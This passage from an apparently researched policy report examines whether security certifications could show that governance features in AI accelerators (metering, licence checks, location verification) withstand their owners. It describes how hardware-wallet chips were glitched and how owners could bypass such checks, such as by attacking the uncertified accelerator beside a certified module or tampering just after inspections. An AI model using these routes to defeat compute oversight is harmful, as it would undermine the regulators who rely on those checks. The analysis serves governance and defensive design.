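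The team's newer work concentrates on these dependencies. *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 10 per cent of all certified products rely on about a dozen components. In a March 2026 presentation covering 5,780 products, two members of the team, Matyas and Švenda, reported that the top ten components were in 16 per cent of active smartcards, down from 23 per cent. They estimated that a cryptographic flaw in one of these components would reach about 70 per cent of the products that depend on it.

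Outside smartcards, the shared parts are often uncertified software. Ukrop and Peňáz (2025), in *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*, searched the public files for mentions of the encryption library OpenSSL. It appears in 1,084 of 6,446 Common Criteria certificates and 819 of 5,049 FIPS ones, about a sixth of each. For network products and operating systems the share is above 35 per cent. A mention does not prove that the product uses the library, but one OpenSSL flaw can affect many certificates at once. The sec-certs correlations between level and severity are also less certain than the published figures suggest, because their significance tests treat products as separate observations, when many contain the same code or are successive versions of one product.

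### Cryptocurrency wallets as a comparison group

A fairer comparison needs certified and uncertified chips that do the same job and attract the same attackers. Hardware wallets come close. These small devices store the seed, a secret number from which all of an owner's cryptocurrency keys derive. A thief who extracts the seed can take the money at once, so attackers have the same motive whichever chip the wallet uses.

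The Trezor One and Trezor T kept the seed in a cheap general-purpose microcontroller with no certificate for tamper resistance. A protection setting in the chip's memory blocks outsiders from reading the rest. Researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken interrupted the supply voltage just as the chip read this setting during start-up, which switched on a built-in loading program that should have stayed off. The loader still blocked memory reads, so they used the same method on that check and read out 256 bytes at a time. The seed was encrypted with the owner's PIN, but a simple program could try every four-digit PIN in under two minutes.

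Kraken needed 15 minutes with the wallet and several hundred dollars of equipment, and estimated that someone could sell a ready-made attack device for about $75. Ledger, a rival wallet maker with its own security laboratory, built a similar tool for about $100 plus a computer. Its attack took five minutes and worked on all of the roughly 20 devices tested. Firmware updates could not fix this, because the attack targets the chip before the wallet's own software starts.

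Trezor's next generation, the Safe 3 and Safe 5, added a certified secure element, Infineon's Optiga Trust M, rated EAL6+. The secure element must verify the PIN before it releases what the wallet needs to decrypt the seed. According to Ledger's *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025), this stops cheap attacks on a stolen wallet. But the Safe 3 still signs transactions on a microcontroller from the old family, and Ledger's team glitched that microcontroller too. They read out the secret that identifies it to the secure element, then installed altered software that Trezor's app accepted as genuine. A criminal could do this to wallets before sale and later steal the buyers' money.

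This evidence is unusually clean because the same people examined a certified and an uncertified chip in the same product. A cheap glitch broke the uncertified chip, while the attackers had to work around the certified one. Ledger has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells wallets built around secure elements. Its account also doesn't describe any attempt to break the certified chip itself, the Optiga, in which Roche found the EUCLEAK timing pattern. The comparison therefore supports a claim about cheap glitches but doesn't show how much effort it would take to break the certified chip.

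Between the two are chips with some physical defences. *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* (Hériveaux, 2020) studied Microchip's ATECC508A, which anyone can buy without a non-disclosure agreement. The chip has sensors against voltage glitches and a metal shield over its circuits, but no defence against lasers, so Hériveaux attacked it with a laser through a microscope lens. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes an attack on its successor that needed two laser faults and no inside information. *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* (Crypto India Magazine, June 2026) reported that Ledger's researchers had used a laser to bypass the firmware check on another new secure element. The maker cannot patch existing devices, although the wallet does not store its keys or PIN on that chip.

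In these cases, countermeasures forced attackers to replace a $100 tool with a laser laboratory. Under ENISA's points table for smartcards, that change alone adds four points. The table below compares the microcontroller attack with three attacks on certified products. The scores are rough and unofficial, and the smartcard table doesn't formally apply to microcontrollers.

| Target | Certification | What the attack takes | Points |
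|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller in the Trezor One and T | None for tamper resistance | About $100 of equipment and 5 minutes per device | 11–15 |
| Athena IDProtect card (Minerva) | EAL4+, but the leaking function was out of scope | A card reader, a laptop and 30 minutes | 13 |
| Infineon RSA keys (ROCA) | AVA_VAN.5, but key generation was unrated | Up to about $40,000 of computing per 2048-bit key, and no access to the chip | 21 |
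| Infineon chip in the YubiKey 5 (EUCLEAK) | AVA_VAN.5 | About €10,000 of equipment, under an hour with the device, then up to a day of analysis | 22, or 30 at most |

The Athena card was no harder to break than the uncertified microcontroller. The two AVA_VAN.5 cases have an advantage of about six to eleven points on the central estimates. That difference matters because a thief with a $75 gadget cannot carry out EUCLEAK, though a competent laboratory can.

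### How well certification predicts tamper resistance

The evidence from chips supports the broadest claim, that certified products resist attack better than uncertified ones. A certified secure element is very likely to withstand the inexpensive glitching attacks that defeat ordinary microcontrollers. The countermeasures probably explain much of this resistance, and a maker could build them without a certificate. But the need to pass an evaluation gives makers a reason to include them, and a buyer who can't inspect the silicon can use the certificate as a sign that they are there. The evidence doesn't extend to firewalls, cameras and other certified products, whose flaws look much like those of open-source software.

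The record doesn't support ranking products by level. EAL has no measurable link to the number of vulnerabilities, and its link to severity comes from products that are mostly not built to resist physical attack. Chip levels vary too little to test for a link, and nobody has the data to test FIPS 140 levels. AVA_VAN is still the better grade to compare because the rules require laboratories to test against stronger attackers at higher grades. The correlations of −0.34 for AVA_VAN and −0.28 for EAL are too close to show that AVA_VAN predicts better.

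The third sense, that a higher level guarantees a minimum attack effort, fails on the most natural scoring. EUCLEAK, an attack worth 22 points, worked on chips whose grade required at least 31. How often this happens is unknown because one library accounts for so many of the affected certificates.

A reasonable planning figure for an AVA_VAN.5 chip is therefore a score in the low twenties. That means an expert would need a few months to work out the attack, and then about a day per device with equipment a university laboratory could afford. Most certified chips have no published break and may be considerably stronger, but a buyer cannot tell which ones are.

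## Judging whether a certified AI chip would withstand its owner

A certification grade that is high enough for a bank may be far too low for a regulator who relies on a governance feature in an AI chip. A bank can accept a card chip that takes an expert a few months to break the first time and a day for each card after that, because a thief gains little from each card and the bank can block it. The regulator faces an attacker who owns the chips, often thousands of them.

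### What an owner would want to change

The proposals most often include location verification, metering and licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe location verification as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to a restricted buyer. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Metering counts the calculations a chip performs, for instance to show that a company kept a training run below a legal threshold. Under offline licensing, the chip works only while it has a valid licence, a signed message from the manufacturer or a regulator.

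These features depend on tamper resistance in different ways. Location verification needs a secret key in the chip. An owner who extracted it could have another computer answer from an approved country while the chip ran elsewhere, so the record of bank-card chips applies fairly directly. A licence check needs no secret in the chip, because anyone can verify a signature with a public key. The owner would try to make the chip skip the check or keep running after it failed. An owner attacking a meter would try to make it undercount. Owners could get round a licence check or a meter without learning any key, as pay-TV subscribers did by taping over a contact.

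A certificate is useful only if the evaluation took this difference into account. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), the EU's scoring guide for devices in protective housings, counts an attack as complete only when the attacker reaches an asset, something the product is supposed to protect. If the security target lists only keys as assets, an attack that stops the meter doesn't count, and the product can pass. Readers of a certificate should therefore check that the assets include the counter and the licence decision. FIPS 140 leaves a similar gap, because a module with tamper response erases its keys, but this stops an accelerator (the chip that does the AI calculations) only if the accelerator cannot compute without them.

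### The card thief and the chip owner

The top Common Criteria grades assume a capable opponent. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft European standard, assumes that chips at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 face attackers with "significant resources and skills". An AI company could fit that description, but the circumstances of the attack are very different.

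| | Stolen bank card | AI chip in its owner's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the device | A thief | The lawful owner |
| Devices to attack | A few, plus cards bought for practice | Possibly more than 100,000 |
| Time available | Days, until the bank blocks the card | Years, for as long as the chip is worth running |
| Who would notice | The cardholder and the bank | Perhaps nobody, unless inspectors visit |
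| Resources | Those of a criminal group | Those of a large company, perhaps with a state behind it |

The number of devices the owner has matters most. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Under ENISA's smartcard rules, an attack on a mass-produced chip counts as impractical if devising it uses up 2,000 samples. That is 2 per cent of a stock of 100,000 accelerators.

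Owners also differ in how openly they can act. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings and proposes matching the defences to each. A company that wants to keep buying chips has to hide its tampering, but a broken seal would not deter a government that has already broken off relations with the supplier. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of these defences to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

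### Certificates for AI hardware in late 2026

Nvidia's H100 is the clearest example of a certified accelerator. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces its FIPS 140-3 validation at level 2, under certificate 5446. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 joined the list of modules under test on 22 February 2024. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates the preceding certificate, 5445, to 28 July 2026, so the H100 probably received its own at about the same time, some 29 months after testing began. By then Nvidia was selling newer generations.

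Level 2 certification is little evidence that a chip would withstand an owner with a laboratory, because it requires tamper evidence but not intrusion detection or side-channel testing. Corsec's announcement does not give the separate level for physical security or the module's boundary, so a reader has to look for both in the security policy. The requirements also concern cryptography, and none of them covers whether a meter counts correctly or whether a licence check can stop the chip.

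Another Nvidia module, the Vera PSC Cryptographic Module, entered NIST's review on 16 September 2026 and was still under review on 6 November, according to sec-certs. Vera is Nvidia's general-purpose processor for AI servers, and PSC presumably stands for a security controller inside it, so a certificate would cover that controller and not an accelerator. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, review is a joint effort, so the agency, the laboratory or the vendor may be responsible for a delay.

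NIST's *IUT List*, which names modules still with testing laboratories, had 225 visible entries on 28 November 2026, none of them from Nvidia. The entries closest to an AI chip were AMD's Versal, a programmable chip, and several encryption components from Google and Intel. For Common Criteria, a buyer can search the public catalogue for the exact chip and check whether its security target includes FPT_PHP.3, the requirement to resist physical tampering.

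Few of the governance features are ready for a laboratory to evaluate. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by maturity and puts on-chip metering among those that still need research. He cites one assessment that found no working prototypes, and another that expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use.

### What a vendor could submit

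When such a feature exists, its maker will have to decide how much of the product to put in front of the laboratory.

| Object of the certificate | What the laboratory would examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A small security module that checks licences or signs location replies | Its keys, its firmware and its resistance to physical attack | The computing chip may run without the module's approval |
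| A tamper-responsive enclosure around the accelerator, its memory and the module | Whether someone can get in without setting off the alarm | An attack may come through the permitted connections |
| The whole accelerator | The module, the computing circuits and the link between them | The chip may be too large to examine thoroughly |

Certifying only the module is the cheapest choice and the most likely one, since vendors already certify security blocks inside larger chips, but it leaves out the part an owner would probably attack first. If the module checks a licence and then signals the accelerator to run, the laboratory can confirm that the module never approves a bad licence and never reveals a key. But nobody has tested how an accelerator outside the certified boundary behaves when the signal is missing or false, so an owner could attack the accelerator instead. Ledger's researchers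 did something similar to the Trezor Safe 3 wallet by attacking the ordinary microcontroller beside its certified secure element.

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a design meant to close this gap. They would put each accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a separate secure processor, through which all data and instructions must pass. An interlock would stop the accelerator from executing anything the processor had not approved. They prefer a separate chip because outsiders can audit it more easily than a block built into a proprietary accelerator. But they concede that someone who intercepted accelerators before assembly might obtain unrestricted ones. To prevent this, they suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator won't work without its own processor. The accelerator would then contain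 a check of its own, and a certificate that didn't cover that check would leave the same gap.

Composite evaluation could cover the pair, but ENISA allows one to three person-months for such work, a figure meant for card software, not for an accelerator.

The designs for metering also differ in how easily a laboratory could examine them. Ansari compares three. Adapting the performance counters that accelerators already contain is the cheapest option, but he considers it the weakest against a hostile owner because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. A single guard processor in an enclosure, as Petrie and colleagues propose, is easier to protect, but the whole scheme then depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would reduce performance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of copies of a security block, each with fewer than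 40,000 transistors, so evaluators could study one in great detail. However, a flaw in the block would be present in all 10,000 copies on a chip, just as the flaw in Infineon's library was present in every chip that used it.

### Putting an accelerator in a strong box

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a modified FIPS 140 level 4 process might suit their enclosure. They name IBM and Private Machines as sellers of level 4 devices in 2024.

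The modifications would be substantial because an accelerator has many more connections than a cryptographic card and produces much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that if the heat from a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres had to pass through two centimetres of solid copper, the chip would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside. That is tolerable in principle, but the margin shrinks as chips use more power. The heat may also interfere with the tamper sensors, which have to distinguish a hot chip from an attack.

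The response would also have to change, because to stop a chip from computing, the enclosure must disable it permanently, for example by blowing many tiny fuses in its circuits. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive accelerator, while a sensor tuned to avoid false alarms might miss a careful intruder. Accelerators also fail often, and repairing them means opening the enclosure. A single enclosure around several accelerators would be quicker to design, but an attacker who defeated it would get all of them.

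Under Common Criteria, an enclosure like this might fall under ENISA's guide for security boxes, which covers devices such as payment terminals and electricity meters. Its points are not comparable with the smartcard points. Using a single working device scores 4 points, and using more than ten multiplies that by five, so devising an attack can earn 20 points for samples alone. That makes sense for a payment terminal, which a criminal has to buy or steal, but an owner with a warehouse of accelerators has already bought them for ordinary business reasons, so the score would overstate the effort. The multiplier also stops rising after ten devices, so an attack that needs 11 gets the same points for samples as one that needs 1,000.

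### Three person-months and 80 billion transistors

Certifying the whole accelerator would bring the link inside the boundary, but the laboratory would have a very large object to examine. ENISA's figure for testing a new smartcard chip is three person-months, or 540 hours at the 180 hours a month in its guide for security boxes. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari, so a tester would have to examine about 148 million an hour to cover them all in 540 hours.

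The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of an accelerator consists of repeated arithmetic units and memory, and evaluators look for ways to reach an asset rather than inspecting every transistor. But an accelerator has far more firmware, internal connections and operating modes than a card chip, and any of them might offer a way round the licence check. About 80 evaluations of much smaller chips missed the EUCLEAK vulnerability, and a larger chip has more places where evaluators could overlook something.

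A vendor could reduce the evaluators' work by keeping the enforcement circuits separate from the rest of the chip and proving that no other part can influence them. Evaluators would then concentrate on that small area and on the proof of separation. The proof would have to cover power and clock supplies as well as logic, because a fault attack can cross boundaries that are in the design but not physically enforced.

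### A pass at the top grade, one day per chip

ENISA's smartcard table is the one most likely to apply to a small security module. To see what an AVA_VAN.5 certificate would allow, suppose the easiest attack on a chip has the following scores in that table.

| Factor | Devising the attack | Points | Repeating it on another chip | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a day | 3 |
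| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 7 | One proficient operator | 2 |
| Knowledge | A document under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Nothing further | 0 |
| Samples | 10 to 29 chips | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Several kinds of bespoke machine | 7 | Specialised equipment | 4 |
| **Total** | | **22** | | **9** |

The sum is 31, so the chip passes at the top grade. Devising the attack takes several specialists and machines that cost more than €200,000 each, but the owner only has to do it once. Each further chip then takes one trained operator between an hour and a day, with equipment that costs less than €200,000. Converting 10,000 chips would take at most 10,000 working days, or 40 people for a year, and a large company could hire that many.

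A 31-point attack that takes an expert more than a month per chip would be far less useful to this owner. Converting 10,000 chips that way would take more than 800 expert-years, at least twenty times the labour, yet both chips would have the same grade on their certificates. Adding the two phases together gives a bank a reasonable summary of the trouble a criminal would face, but the effort per chip matters much more to a regulator with a large fleet, who would do well to set a separate minimum for it. The existing rules set no such minimum, though the laboratory's confidential report gives the score for each phase.

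The two points for the document are also doubtful here, because a customer who buys thousands of accelerators may have signed the non-disclosure agreement. Without those points, the attack scores 29, which is in the band for moderate attackers.

### No grade above the top one

The highest band begins at 31 points and has no upper limit. An attack that needed the highest-scoring numbered entry for every factor would score 41 for devising and 35 for repeating, 76 in all, before small additions for packaging. Attacks scoring 31 and 76 lead to the same AVA_VAN.5. An attack could also reach this band on its devising score alone. Devising one that took over four months, experts in several fields, documents known to only a few of the vendor's staff, more than 100 chips and several bespoke machines would score 32.

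The individual factors are also capped. The longest time category is "over four months", so a five-month project scores the same as a two-year one. Two experts from different fields score the same as a national laboratory with two hundred. A well-equipped criminal laboratory might manage the attack at 31 points, while a state could spend years on a much harder one and use its intelligence services to get the documents. The grade doesn't indicate which attacker a particular chip would stop.

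FIPS 140 doesn't score the effort an attack takes, so it can't be used to estimate how much effort an owner would need to break into a chip. Petrie and colleagues, who want protection that holds even against states, conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very hard to bypass. They do not know whether a state could bypass one, or what it would cost to repeat the attack on each further device.

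### Stopping tampering or finding it afterwards

The proposals disagree about whether AI chips need that much resistance. Petrie and colleagues chose an enclosure that disables the chip because it could work where inspectors have no access or nobody could enforce a penalty. CNAS proposes starting with firmware licences as an extra precaution, then making chips that show evidence of tampering, and later making chips hard enough to break that inspections matter less. Ansari treats tamper evidence as the final goal. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against states among the unsolved problems.

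The main issue is whether inspectors can visit. If they can, they need to check only a modest sample. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and has tampered with some of them. If the inspectors have a complete list, choose chips at random and recognise every broken seal, their chances of finding at least one tampered chip are as follows.

| Chips tampered with | Chips inspected | Chance of finding one |
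|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 96% |
| 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 10 | 300 | 26% |

Inspection is therefore good at catching cheating that involves thousands of chips, as a forbidden training run would, but poor at catching an owner who opens ten chips to learn how they work. That owner could finish the laborious first phase of an attack unnoticed, then quickly convert the remaining chips once detection no longer mattered.

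Inspections may also find tampering too late. Petrie and colleagues accept tamper evidence only where misuse does not need immediate prevention. If inspectors visited every six months, an owner who opened the chips the day after a visit would have nearly six months of unrestricted use. Inspectors also cannot check the seal on a chip that is missing from the data centre. They need to know which chips exist and who has them, so CNAS pairs inspection with a system for tracking ownership.

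The calculation also assumes that tampering always leaves a trace an inspector can recognise. If inspectors miss half of the broken seals, they need to examine about twice as many chips for the same result, and if the owner learns to open and reclose a chip perfectly, no number is enough. Neither FIPS 140 level 2 nor the Common Criteria requirement for tamper evidence measures how much effort it takes to restore a seal on an accelerator. A laboratory could measure that effort with a points table, provided the security target lists the seal as something to protect and counts an undetected reopening as a successful attack. This would be a smaller and more realistic job than certifying that a chip with 80 billion transistors can resist attack by a state.

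CNAS recommends a kind of testing that certification lacks. The US government would hire teams to attack the chips and pay outsiders who report flaws, beginning with a public prize for breaking the security features of AI chips already on sale. Export licences could then be loosened as a chip's defences held up in more hostile settings. This is a sensible addition because outside researchers found both ROCA and EUCLEAK, and because such testing isn't limited to the three months a laboratory has. Until chips have withstood these attacks, a regulator should not leave them uninspected with an owner who has a strong reason to break them, whatever grade their security module holds.

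## Judging whether foreign buyers and regulators could rely on the certifier

A regulator wants a certificate to show that the owner of an AI chip cannot disable its governance feature. A foreign buyer wants to know that the chip has no undeclared functions, such as sending out data or shutting down on a command from abroad. For certification to support cross-border rules, one certificate has to convince both, and they may be governments that distrust each other.

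China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, raised the buyer's concern publicly on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It demanded that the company explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). According to TRT World's translation, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

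Nvidia replied that evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a means of remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The article adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia later wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should not have such functions either. Neither the accusation nor the denial came with evidence that an outsider could check, which a certificate is supposed to provide.

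### What the existing certificates offer each side

FIPS 140 and Common Criteria mostly address the regulator's concern. An AVA_VAN grade rates how hard it is for an attacker other than the vendor to defeat the declared protections. The vendor writes the security target, supplies the design documents and delivers the samples, so a laboratory that suspected the vendor would have little independent material to work from.

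A few requirements relate to the buyer's concern. At the middle and upper assurance levels, the vendor must describe every interface to the product's security functions, and smartcard evaluators look for test functions that the maker forgot to remove. Under FIPS 140, the vendor must list the module's ports and services, and a tester who found an undocumented command could object to it. But the vendor writes these lists, they cover only the certified part of the product, and nobody has to search for anything they omit.

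Protecting a device against its owner also makes it harder for the buyer to inspect, since the buyer is often the owner. The opaque cover that FIPS 140 requires at level 2 hides the circuits from the buyer's engineers as well as from thieves. A level 4 envelope erases the keys if the buyer opens it to inspect the device. A vendor that published its design to reassure foreign buyers could lose the points that Common Criteria awards for keeping the design secret.

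Certification does not help a buyer who fears a function that the vendor has openly declared. Under offline licensing, for example, the issuer can refuse to renew licences. Certifying that the mechanism works would only confirm that the issuer can cut the buyer off. A contract or treaty limiting when the issuer may refuse would help this buyer more than any certificate.

### Whose certificates other countries accept

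About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan and India, have signed the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which commits them to accept one another's certificates without repeating the evaluation. Since 2014 this commitment has covered evaluations up to EAL2, plus procedures for handling flaws. It also covers evaluations against jointly written protection profiles, which can include requirements up to EAL4.

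EAL2 includes only AVA_VAN.2, which tests resistance to attackers with basic attack potential. If the French agency ANSSI certified a governance module at AVA_VAN.5, the United States would normally have to recognise only the part up to EAL2, though it could choose to accept the rest. The same limit applies to Malaysia and Singapore, which also belong to the arrangement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that both countries are subject to new American rules on remote access to AI servers.

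European governments have gone further in recognising one another's certificates. An older agreement called SOG-IS covered certificates up to EAL4 for most products, and up to the highest levels for smartcards and devices with security boxes. EUCC certificates are now valid throughout the EU, but a country outside it needs an agreement with the Union before its own certificates count there. FIPS 140 has no comparable arrangement. The United States and Canada run it together, and other governments can choose whether to use its results.

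China is outside both recognition groups. It has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, and the state body CNITSEC issues certificates against it. The Chinese standard for cryptographic modules, GM/T 0028, follows ISO/IEC 19790, the document behind FIPS 140-3, and also has four levels. Chinese and German engineers could therefore write nearly identical requirements for a governance feature, but neither government would have to accept the other's result.

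American vendors also have reason to be cautious. In 2017 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future linked CNITSEC to China's Ministry of State Security. A vendor that sent its chip to CNITSEC for evaluation might be giving a foreign intelligence service the design and any weakness the laboratory found.

### Access to the full design

A certifier can vouch only for what it has examined. If the target of evaluation on an AI chip is only a small security module, the laboratory will know nothing about the billions of other transistors, which could just as easily contain an undeclared function.

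Vendors have sometimes shown more to a wary government. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let China's CNITSEC inspect the Windows source code. The UK went much further with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire examined the equipment that Huawei sold to British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff held British security clearances, and from 2014 a board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency, supervised it.

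The centre had the source code and years to study it, but its board wrote in 2018 that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control, and repeated the judgement in 2019. One problem was the poor quality of the code. The centre found 70 full copies of four different versions of the encryption library OpenSSL in a single mobile base station product. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but an inspector would struggle to tell a deliberate weakness from an ordinary bug in code that disorderly.

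The Huawei case is evidence both for and against relying on design access. Evaluators working for the buyer's government found serious defects that a one-off certification might have missed, and they were free to report unwelcome conclusions even though the vendor paid them. But full access did not settle whether the UK should rely on the equipment. The UK ordered Huawei equipment out of its 5G networks in July 2020, mainly because American sanctions had made Huawei's chip supply uncertain.

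An accelerator's design would be harder to share with a laboratory. It is among its maker's most valuable secrets, and American export rules control the technical data for advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. A vendor could not lawfully give a full design to a laboratory in China without a US government licence.

### A certifier that the exporting state cannot steer

Foreign buyers have a specific reason to doubt American certification in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006 and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In each round it multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the x-coordinate of the result as the new *s*. It then multiplies *Q* by the new *s* and outputs all but the top 16 bits of that point's x-coordinate.

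Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *e* × *Q*. That person sees one output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recovers a short list of candidates for the point *s* × *Q*. Multiplying the right one by *e* gives

*e* × *s* × *Q* = *s* × *P*

and the x-coordinate of this point is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate was right. From then on, the attacker can predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys. Other people cannot practically work out *e*, because that would mean solving the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography rests.

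Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility at a conference in August 2007 and demonstrated it with their own points. NIST's standard didn't explain where the official *P* and *Q* had come from. It let users generate other points, but a product had to use the official ones to get FIPS 140 validation. NIST didn't advise against the generator until September 2013, after newspapers drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. It later removed the generator from the standard. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows *e*, but the suspicion of a backdoor is well founded.

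Unlike in ROCA or EUCLEAK, the suspected weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG was in NIST's requirement itself. A vendor could implement the generator exactly as required, and a laboratory could test it correctly against known answers, without removing the weakness. More diligent laboratories or a better choice of who pays them would not have helped. In NIST's favour, the standard was public, so two outsiders could spot the problem about a year after publication. An advisory committee told NIST in 2014 that it must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

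If Nvidia had answered the Cyberspace Administration with a FIPS certificate, a US agency would have been vouching for an American chip to officials who suspected the US government. A certificate from Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI would be better evidence, since neither agency answers to Washington. Chinese officials could still object that Washington presses its allies on chip policy. For example, the MATCH Act, which Congress is considering this winter, would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking equipment (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

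A certifier based in a neutral country is not necessarily trustworthy either. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, sold devices to more than 100 governments. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and weakened its machines. Crypto AG was a vendor rather than a certifier, but a buyer who trusts a laboratory because it is in a neutral country could make the same mistake as one who trusted Crypto AG because it was Swiss.

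Several certifiers from rival states would be more convincing than one supposedly neutral certifier. If laboratories in two opposed countries examined the same design and neither objected, any hidden function would have had to escape both. This inference depends on the laboratories working separately, and the 80 evaluations that missed the EUCLEAK flaw were not done separately.

### Whether the chip that arrives is the one the laboratory tested

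EUCC requires vendors to promise that their products match the evaluated one, but that promise is of little use to a buyer who suspects the vendor. The Huawei centre tried to check the match for software by rebuilding the program from the source code it had read and comparing the result with the program running in British networks. Huawei's build process was so complicated that the board could not generally be sure the two matched.

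With hardware, the equivalent check destroys the chip. A laboratory strips away its layers, photographs each one with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design files. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One group altered the design files in 40 places, and another found 37 of the changes by comparing the files with pictures of the real chips. The three it missed were all on the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. Leading AI accelerators have much finer circuits and many more of them, so the method would probably do worse on them.

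The number of chips a buyer must destroy depends on the kind of tampering it fears. If the vendor hid a function in the design, every chip contains it, and one specimen is enough in principle. But an intelligence agency might tamper with only a few chips on their way to a particular customer. As with inspections for broken seals, a buyer would need a random sample of about 300 to be fairly sure of catching an altered chip if one in a hundred had been altered. At perhaps $30,000 each, 300 accelerators would cost $9 million, excluding laboratory fees.

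The buyer also needs the true design files for the comparison. Without them, the laboratory can confirm only that the chips are all alike, which helps against tampering in transit but not against a function the vendor built in.

### Firmware after the certificate

An accelerator receives firmware updates throughout its life, and any of them could add a function that no laboratory has examined. Regulators want the chip to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, because otherwise the owner could install firmware that removes the governance feature. But the signature check also means that only the manufacturer, and not the buyer, can change the chip's behaviour.

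A harmful change to a product can be very small. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its ScreenOS firewalls with a value of *Q* that it had chosen. In 2012 someone replaced that value in the source code without authorisation. Whoever knew the matching *e* could then decrypt VPN traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper distributed the altered code in its own releases, so customers who installed every update on time received it. The company discovered the change only in late 2015.

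The rules on re-evaluating changed products partly control this, but EUCC lets vendors send urgent patches to customers before the laboratory has seen them. This makes sense for defending against outside hackers, but a buyer who distrusts the vendor is most at risk during that time.

### Finding what nobody declared

Functional tests are almost useless for finding deliberately hidden behaviour. If a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all. The tester would instead have to find the circuit or code that recognises the number, which again depends on access to the design.

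Inspecting a chip's circuits may not reveal sabotage. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni et al., 2013) showed how a manufacturer could sabotage a random number generator modelled on Intel's without adding a wire or a transistor. Changing the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, in a few transistors made parts of the circuit always give the same value. The generator's output was then far less random than it appeared, but it still passed the built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes with the right technique, though this takes extra work on every layer concerned.

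So far, outsiders have done more than certifiers to uncover hidden functions. Shumow and Ferguson found the Dual_EC_DRBG problem in a published standard, and academics found the ROCA pattern by examining keys from the chips. Both groups had something public to study. A closed accelerator design would give outsiders much less to study, so failing to find a backdoor in one would be weak evidence that it has none.

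None of the five conditions is fully met today for an AI chip. Checking the delivered hardware is probably the easiest, at least for chips with coarser circuits, and checking for hidden functions is the hardest. A buyer who worries only about careless engineering can still rely on a European certificate at a high attack rating. A government that suspects the exporting state would need evidence that neither scheme currently produces.

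### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US Chip Security Act was close to becoming law by 5 December 2026, but Congress had not passed it. The House bill dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Faisal reports that on 3 December 2026 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a ban on selling the strongest AI chips to China. Congress was expected to release the package within days, so the final wording could differ from the earlier texts.

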